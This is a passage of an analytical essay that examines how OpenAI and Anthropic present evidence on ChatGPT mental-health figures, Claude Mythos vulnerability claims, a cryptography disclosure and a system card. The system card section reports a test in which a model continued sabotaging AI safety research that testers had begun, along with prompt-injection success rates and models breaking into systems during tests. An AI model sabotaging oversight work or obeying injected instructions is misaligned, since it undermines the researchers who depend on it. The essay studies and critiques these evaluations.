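It is also unclear how much distress to expect in a group this size without ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies". Platformer reported that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would have them in any given week, and the share would be higher if the thoughts lasted longer. OpenAI's 0.15% is lower, but it counts only people who wrote something explicit about suicide to ChatGPT,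 and it covers users of all ages around the world. People who don't use ChatGPT leave no conversations to search, so a fair comparison would need a survey that asked the same questions of similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

Even a higher rate among users would not show that ChatGPT had caused the distress, because people who are already unwell may seek it out. eMarketer cites a survey of 499 American adults who had mental health conditions and used chatbots. Almost half used them for mental health support, and 90% of those said access was a main reason. Vaile Wright, a psychologist interviewed by Michigan Public, thought people turn to chatbots because they feel they would burden other people. Telling ChatGPT about their distress may have made some of the 1.2 million people safer and put others in more danger, but OpenAI's figures count them all together.

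Clinicians have disagreed about how much to blame the chatbots. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times called the harm "foreseeable and preventable". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, treats the causal link as not yet established and notes that the 0.07% could include psychosis unrelated to AI. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* worried most about people already prone to psychosis because of their age, underlying mental health or social situation. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 24 responses called for safeguards and regulation, and 15 called for independent, long-term evidence to replace anecdotes. Nine stressed benefits and access, and some of these argued that the number of people who get no care is also a safety problem.

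*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from an open survey, the largest collection of individual cases among these sources. In 44.9% of them, the person seemed to have developed a mental illness for the first time, and in 11.4% an existing illness seemed to have got worse. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide, 30 described ongoing symptoms, and only eight described a recovery. People chose to send in these reports because something had gone wrong, so the reports can't show how common such harm is or how many users a chatbot has helped. They do describe what happened to people afterwards, which OpenAI's post does not, because the company graded ChatGPT's responses and did not follow up the users who received them.

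### Adler's demand for a comparison

On October 14, two weeks before the post, Altman announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticized the company over GPT-4.1, replied in *The New York Times* the day after the figures came out. He had led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, when it banned erotic uses partly because some users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots. Adler called the figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months" and demanded that the company "Prove it", as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*.

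Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety, according to a version of the essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He had argued earlier, in a post quoted by Raicu, that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A fixed schedule, like the one British lawmakers had asked Google for, would help counter this tendency.

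He was right that the October figures could not support Altman's claim, because a single measurement can't show that a problem has shrunk. OpenAI did have evidence that ChatGPT's responses had improved, but that is a narrower claim and may or may not mean that fewer people came to harm.

OpenAI may have left out earlier figures because it didn't have them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *Times* investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that when the disturbing conversations were first building up, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. But to calculate a 65% reduction since August, OpenAI must have measured how the August model responded, so it could probably have published at least that starting rate.

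OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and users changed, and that future figures might not be directly comparable with past ones. The warning is fair, but a company that improves its detector can still make its figures comparable by running the new version on a sample of old conversations, if it still has them, and publishing both results. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its new tests retrospectively on the August model.

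Adler's comparison would also have been hard to interpret. If 100 million new users joined and none of them talked about suicide, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%, although just as many people would be in distress. Most of the distress may also have causes outside ChatGPT, so the rate might hardly change even if every response were perfect. A more useful series would report how often ChatGPT encourages a delusion or gives dangerous advice, as a share of the conversations where it could, along with the number of people affected.

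### What OpenAI has published since

Newton had hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. OpenAI described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and promised a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify. Much of the post dealt with lawsuits, which a California court was combining into one proceeding. In August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* and Michigan Public still relied on the October 2025 rates.

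OpenAI regularly publishes other data on how people around the world use ChatGPT. This series, called Signals, is meant to inform debate about jobs and the economy. OpenAI says it protects privacy by sharing patterns rather than individual messages, and the same approach could work for figures on distress.

In March 2026, amid worries among investors and staff, OpenAI dropped the erotica plan that had prompted Adler's essay, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). One problem was that OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time.

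In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users under 18, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, and on October 7 it published its first report on teenagers' use. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters story relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). An average reveals little about the heaviest users, who worry clinicians most, and 2% of a large group can still be a lot of teenagers. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, which it took as a sign that its measures were working. Many of them might have stopped anyway, and to find out, OpenAI would have to compare them with teenagers in equally long sessions who saw no reminder.

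On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for children. Its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, no alert reached the parents' accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that it had kept some accounts linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had ever produced an alert, as 凤凰网 reported.

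A dozen or so test accounts can't establish how often alerts fail for real families. OpenAI is in a position to know, and in its August publication *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute had already asked for the failure rate and the usual delay. Parents need both numbers to judge whether the absence of an alert means their child is safe.

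## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a danger whose evidence cannot yet be published

When Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of severe flaws in widely used software. It withheld most of its evidence because describing such a flaw before a fix exists may help attackers use it. Anthropic thus gave a good reason for withholding evidence, whereas OpenAI never explained why it left out the error rates behind its mental health figures. The public still had to judge an alarming claim from the small part of the evidence that Anthropic considered safe to publish.

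### Thousands of flaws and a restricted release

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every leading operating system and browser. The company would not offer the model to the public. Instead, eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations would use it to find and fix flaws before models like it became common. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

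*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a longer post published the same day, gave the technical evidence. It described several flaws that already had fixes. One, unnoticed for 27 years, let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the operating system FreeBSD, gave an attacker full control of certain servers. Outsiders could examine these flaws, which makes them good evidence that the model could find old and serious ones. But Anthropic picked the examples, and a handful of examples can't show how many more flaws there are.

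Carlini and colleagues wrote in their introduction that over 99% of "the vulnerabilities we've found" had no patch yet, so it would be irresponsible to describe them. Later in the post they gave the same figure for "potential vulnerabilities", which is more accurate because people had checked only a small part of the model's reports. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought that Anthropic was withholding details of thousands of confirmed flaws.

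Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by asking both to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic said in a footnote that the test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Critics criticised the test for this omission, which limits what the results show about attacks on real browsers. The comparison still holds because both models had the same advantage.

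### What a hash can prove

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that readers would find some of their claims hard to verify, so they published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash, or write a different document with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash now and the document later, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company had this exact document when it published the hash.

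A hash is very weak evidence until the company publishes the document behind it. Anthropic noted in the post that the files behind its hashes "could be empty". Fifteen documents also can't prove that there are thousands of flaws. The hashes did make bluffing riskier, because Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, and people would notice if it didn't.

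In May Anthropic added a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. This rule is valuable because without it a company could publish hashes for thousands of doubtful findings and keep only those that proved correct. The dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in the ledger. An outsider who wants to prove when Anthropic made a claim needs a saved copy of the page.

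### From 198 reports to "thousands"

Anthropic based its statement about severity on a review of 198 of the model's reports by outside security contractors it hired. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more rated "high", the next level down. The launch announcement repeated the "thousands" without mentioning the 198 reports or the condition.

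Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put the small number of reviews in its headline. But 198 reviews can be enough to support a claim about thousands of flaws. If they are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.044

The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true agreement rate would probably be between 85% and 93%. The number of unreviewed findings hardly affects this margin, just as pollsters can survey a large country with a thousand interviews.

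The main problem is that Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 they reviewed were not a random sample. Suppose a model reports 5,000 flaws, and reviewers agree with its rating for 89% of the 500 it considers worst but for only half of the other 4,500. A company that reviews 198 of the worst 500 will measure about 89%, with a margin of error of 4 points, but the rate for all 5,000 is 54%. Reviewing all 500 would still give an estimate 35 points too high.

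The selection could also have made the model look worse, because Anthropic would have included many findings that the model had exaggerated by choosing those with the highest ratings. The margin of error covers only random sampling error, so readers can't use it to judge the size or direction of this bias.

Six weeks later, Anthropic published a larger check in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. If reviewers had agreed exactly with 89% of these ratings, at least 89% of the findings would have stayed high or critical. The shortfall of almost 27 points is about six times the margin of error. The later reviewers may have been stricter, or the first 198 findings may have been unusually clear.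 Either way, readers who relied on the 89% would have greatly overestimated the findings' severity.

Anthropic's claim of "thousands" would still hold if many of the severity ratings were wrong. By May the model had reported 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source software, and reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of them. Using the 62.4% rate, Anthropic estimated a total of nearly 3,900. Even if only about one in five of the unconfirmed flaws deserved its rating, the total would pass 2,000. Anthropic could have made this argument in April instead of relying on an 89% agreement rate.

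The software's maintainers have been harder to convince than the reviewers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings in the public ledger. He reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that high. The comparison covers only findings with both ratings, which may not be typical, but Anthropic's own May results point in the same direction.

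Anthropic made another extrapolation in October. It announced that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that it had verified 5,500 more in open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the company said that the partner data came from a survey of only some partners, and that it expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". If that applies to the number of flaws, the missing partners must have found at least four times as many as those in the survey. They may have, but partners with more to report may also have been more likely to answer, and Anthropic gave readers no way to check.

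### How far ahead of other models was it?

A model can find thousands of real flaws without being much better than the models that attackers already have. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that researchers had worried about such abilities for years, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. The same improvement sounds much larger when expressed as a failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

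Newport's most striking evidence came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a firm that also uses AI to look for flaws. Fort gave eight small, cheap models the FreeBSD code in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw, and all eight spotted it. Newport also cited a similar report from the chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader pointed out in a comment that the chief executive was describing AISLE's experiment, so Newport had counted the same evidence twice.

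The same reader quoted a caveat from AISLE's report, which said that AISLE had given the models "the vulnerable function directly, often with contextual hints". A function is a small section of a program. Mythos Preview had started with the whole program and had to work out where to look, so AISLE's task was much easier. AISLE anticipated this objection and argued that a well-designed system would narrow down the code for the model anyway. That may be true, but AISLE would need to run small models on whole programs to show it. Its experiment is good evidence that recognizing this flaw did not require a leading model, but it does little to show that a small model would have found the flaw.

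The British government's AI Security Institute, which had run similar tests on AI systems since 2023, got early access to Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, as summarized in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

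With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* emphasized that the tests also did not show that the model could reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. In May the institute tested a newer version. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

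These results are the best answer to critics who thought Mythos Preview was only a slightly better Opus 4.6, though they don't make it unique. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had estimated in February that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. GPT-5.5's performance weakens any claim that Anthropic had a lasting lead, but it strengthens the warning, because Anthropic had told software makers to prepare for other companies' models to catch up.

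The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that people believed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "which is just not true". The British simulations don't settle this, because they tested attacks on networks rather than the search for unknown flaws. Mozilla has more relevant evidence: it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A more thorough search may explain part of the increase, but Mozilla had no reason to fix hundreds of flaws that weren't real.

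### What the counts show by November

Anthropic publishes running totals for its work on open-source software and last updated them on November 2. Alan Coopersmith copied the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
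| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |

The November result can look good or bad depending on which total the patches are compared with. The 629 patches cover 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, twice the share in May, but under 2% of everything the models flagged. According to Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), outside firms confirmed that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed were real. The reviewed findings are about 17% of the total, and the confirmed ones include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic explains both points on the page and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

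In May Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. And volunteer maintainers were so overwhelmed that some had asked the company to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, Anthropic had found fixes for fewer than 40% of them. The low number is probably due more to overwhelmed maintainers than to the 90-day window.

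Anthropic also wrote in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. Averaging only the patched flaws leaves out the slow ones, so readers could infer very little from this figure about how long the rest would take.

VulnCheck made its own counting mistakes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes, bringing the total to 217. This is the number of entries that the ledger marks as fixed. The dashboard had a broader count of patches, which Garrity himself had reported as 421 in September and which reached 629 in November, a rise of 208. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out the difference between the two totals and noted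 that VulnCheck ended its post with an advertisement for its own products. (Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search for flaws, so he has an interest in the subject as well.)

Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600, and took this as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had counted some of its discoveries more than once. Anthropic acknowledged this and reduced three of its totals in November.

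The experience of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, explains why maintainers are frustrated. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that the April announcement was "an amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure". Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team concluded that one was a real but low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Curl later received 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess.

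Curl is one heavily scrutinized program and can't represent hundreds of others. Stenberg also doesn't dismiss AI in general. In *curl up 2026 summary* he wrote that AI-written reports to curl had gone from "slop" to "high quality chaos" by about March 2026. But curl shows why a high share of real findings may not mean there is much danger. A report can correctly identify a fault that no attacker could use, and a maintainer still has to spend hours finding that out.

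VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic, and argued that this did not match the claimed danger. But the number would be low whether Anthropic had exaggerated the threat or the restricted release had worked and maintainers had fixed the worst flaws before attackers found them. It is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. The incidents of summer 2026, in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, are stronger evidence that AI models can attack real targets.

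By November, it was clear that the model had found real flaws in large numbers and was a marked advance on its predecessor. The early sceptics were right that it rated many flaws as more severe than they were, and that competitors would soon match it. Nobody outside the partner companies can yet check most of the 129,000 flaws that make up the bulk of Anthropic's total.

### Danger as a selling point

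Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch, and Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic did stand to gain from it. It gave partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). In August it put the successor model, Mythos 5, into a commercial security product. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe.

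In the announcement, Anthropic also presented the model's abilities as another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and said it had been discussing the model with American officials.

The warning may still be true, but Anthropic's motive makes the announcement weaker evidence for it, because the company might have made a similar announcement if it had found much less. The British tests and Mozilla's fixes are stronger evidence than anything in the launch post because they come from people who don't share that motive.

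Anthropic also gave up general sales of the model while the restriction lasted. The cost is hard to estimate because scarcity can make a product more desirable. But a pure marketing campaign would not have needed a ledger that let critics count every withdrawn finding.

Tom's Hardware sometimes overstated its case. It reported that Mythos could not exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic had reported failure only for attacks from outside the machine. The model produced nearly a dozen working exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on it. Tom's Hardware was right about the flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which Anthropic's launch announcement promoted as having survived for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues wrote in the technical post that this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

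Governments mostly took the warning seriously, but a review by the law firm Stephenson Harwood found that, despite disagreement about the model, "governments thought they needed independent verification". In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems and said "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, gave a similar timescale in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

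These warnings add less evidence than the same number of independent findings would. Several signatories of the open letter were AI developers or Glasswing partners, and the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

Banks were among the first users. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Anthropic reported that the model had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is good advertising, but detecting fraud is not evidence of how many software flaws the model had found.

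### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic faced the problem of withheld evidence again in December, this time together with OpenAI. On December 2, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

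The warnings may not conflict, since a threat can be serious for secret government networks without being immediate or widespread. But readers had to work this out without any technical details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

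This wording leaves room for a later threat to the public, or an immediate one to somebody else. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) puts the companies' statement in its headline. The statement may calm readers, but it is true of every weakness in a piece of mathematics, dangerous or harmless, so it is not evidence about the danger. A weakness becomes dangerous when someone learns how to use it, and in this case that knowledge was new.

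The companies' own plans were the most informative part of the statement. Both had intended to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, and now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027. Changing a large company's cryptography is expensive, so a company that thought the weaknesses trivial would be unlikely to rush. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported both of the statement's messages, that a collapse of encryption was not imminent and that organizations should still move faster.

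In July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. It gave the details because neither attack affected any system in use. Its willingness to publish when it was safe supports the security explanation for its secrecy in December.

Full publication also lets outsiders check the July results. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only speeds up a calculation, like the one on AES, is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts must still check that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

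Outsiders could do neither in December, so they needed someone with access to vouch for the discovery. The US government came closest. It treated the discoveries as real and called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and its National Security Agency employs expert codebreakers. But it had also worked with the companies on what to disclose, so it was not fully independent. The two companies' separate discoveries also support each other, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Anthropic's claim in April had less direct support, because the AI Security Institute had tested what Mythos Preview could do but had not checked the list of thousands of flaws.

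In other ways the public had less to go on than in April, with no fixed examples to examine and no hashes. Each company could have published a hash of its technical report, with random text added to the report so that nobody could guess the contents. The hash would have revealed nothing about the affected algorithms, but it would have let readers check later what the companies knew on December 5, including whether they had good grounds for writing that the weaknesses were no immediate threat.

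## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card: worse results under a reassuring summary

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published 319 pages of evidence about a single model in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, far more than the almost nonexistent evidence in its December cryptography statement with OpenAI six months later. Several of the safety results in the system card were worse than those of earlier Claude models. The two-page executive summary omits some of these results and describes the rest only vaguely.

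Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It offered Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a few vetted partners.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card but did not test the models. Researchers led by Michael Riegler compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how open each company was and whether outsiders could verify its results. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a short article about the full report, they highlighted three results that had got worse. They wrote that Anthropic had disclosed all three, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

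| Result | Page | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sabotaging safety research after testers wrote the first steps | 130 | 14% | 2% | 1% | Test not mentioned |
| Fell for instructions hidden in web pages, without extra safeguards | 97 | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% | Test not mentioned |
| Responded appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt | 79 | 54% | 70% | 61% | "Some regressions", "largely dealt with" |

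### Sabotage that the testers began

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety projects while working as a research agent. It saw no sabotage when the model began a task from scratch. In a second version of the test, the institute wrote the opening steps so that the model appeared to have already started undermining the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

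Simula reported that Mythos 5 was "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. That matches the comparison with Mythos Preview, but the ratio is fourteen against the Opus models. Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates. It also omits that the testers had begun the sabotage, so readers would assume the model started it by itself. The institute's result for sabotage of that kind was zero.

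The multiplier is also less exact than it sounds. The published rates are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5.4 to 9.7, even before allowing for chance. The institute's account in the card omits the number of runs. If there were 100 runs per model, 14 cases against 2 would be consistent with a true ratio from about 1.6 to 30.

In the executive summary, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview". That can be accurate as an average even if one measure gets much worse. If a score averages 20 equally weighted measures and one of them rises from 2% to 14%, the score rises by only 0.6 points. Anthropic did mention the result in a longer list of key findings on page 100, but left out the rates and added that it did not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous".

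Anthropic had some reason to leave the test out of the summary, since the institute acknowledged that models may never encounter such a situation in real use. But the institute also called the increase "noteworthy", partly because a model could drift into misconduct and then persist in it. Anthropic included Mythos 5's stronger preference than Opus 4.8 for creative and narrative tasks in the summary, so it could also have included a sentence on the most worrying finding from a government tester.

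Other outside tests gave mixed results. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and reported a partial regression from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price-fixing. But on Petri, a public set of behavioural tests, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. "Roughly comparable" was therefore a defensible overall judgement, but it did not indicate that one result had changed so much.

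### Instructions hidden in web pages

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads as it works. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 performed "broadly comparably" to the two older models on prompt injection tests, and highlighted the best result yet on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. On that benchmark, an attacker had a 4.8% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts against Mythos 5 and a 6.1% chance against Mythos Preview.

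In the browser test, which used 129 simulated environments, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about five times as often as attacks on Mythos Preview. In the summary, Anthropic mentioned the coding and computer-use tests, in which Mythos 5 scored between the two older models, but not the browser test.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The Gray Swan benchmark uses a selection of known attacks, and Claude models had been getting close to the best possible score on it for several releases. The summary featured the Gray Swan result and left out the browser test, which Anthropic had designed to be harder and which was more informative.

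Simula's claim that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against these attacks is true only for some comparisons. Most people never had access to Mythos Preview, so for them the relevant change was from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. With the safeguards Anthropic had in place at the time, attacks on coding agents succeeded less often against the new model (0.41%) than against Opus 4.8 (2.09%), but attacks in the browser succeeded more often (6.5%, compared with 0.5%).

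Anthropic developed new browser safeguards in response and reported that no attack got past them in any of the 129 environments. It had not yet deployed the safeguards in its products when it published the card.

### Conversations about self-harm

Simula's criticism of the summary is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledged that the model's responses in that area had got worse. It said updates to the system prompt on Claude.ai, its chat service, had largely dealt with the problem. With that prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of long conversations, compared with 58% without it.

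The decline from Mythos Preview's 70% to Mythos 5's 54% is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 16 points. The card gives a margin of 13 points for Mythos Preview's score and 14 points for Mythos 5's. If these are 95% margins, the difference has a margin of about 19 points, so chance alone could explain it. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall. For example, it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute.

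The description "largely dealt with" applies only to Claude.ai. Other companies build products on the model without Anthropic's system prompt, and on page 80 Anthropic encouraged them to add comparable safeguards. The new prompt also did less to stop the model from validating self-harm as an effective way of coping. A company building a counselling app would have learned much less from the summary than from pages 79 and 80.

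### A check for omissions

Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment section with internal staff discussions and look for misrepresentations or missing concerns. The alignment section covers the sabotage test but not the browser or self-harm results. According to the model's review, every substantive concern appeared in the draft with figures. Anthropic thought the review was broadly reasonable but a little too warm in tone.

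A check like this can find a missing result, but a complete section can still have a one-sided summary. Readers learned only from the review that staff had expected some of the regressions as likely consequences of improving other aspects of the model. The card did not explain the reasoning behind those trade-offs.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed in the first version of the card that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests related to developing leading AI models. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, this limit would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the card.

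Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected some people to ignore them.

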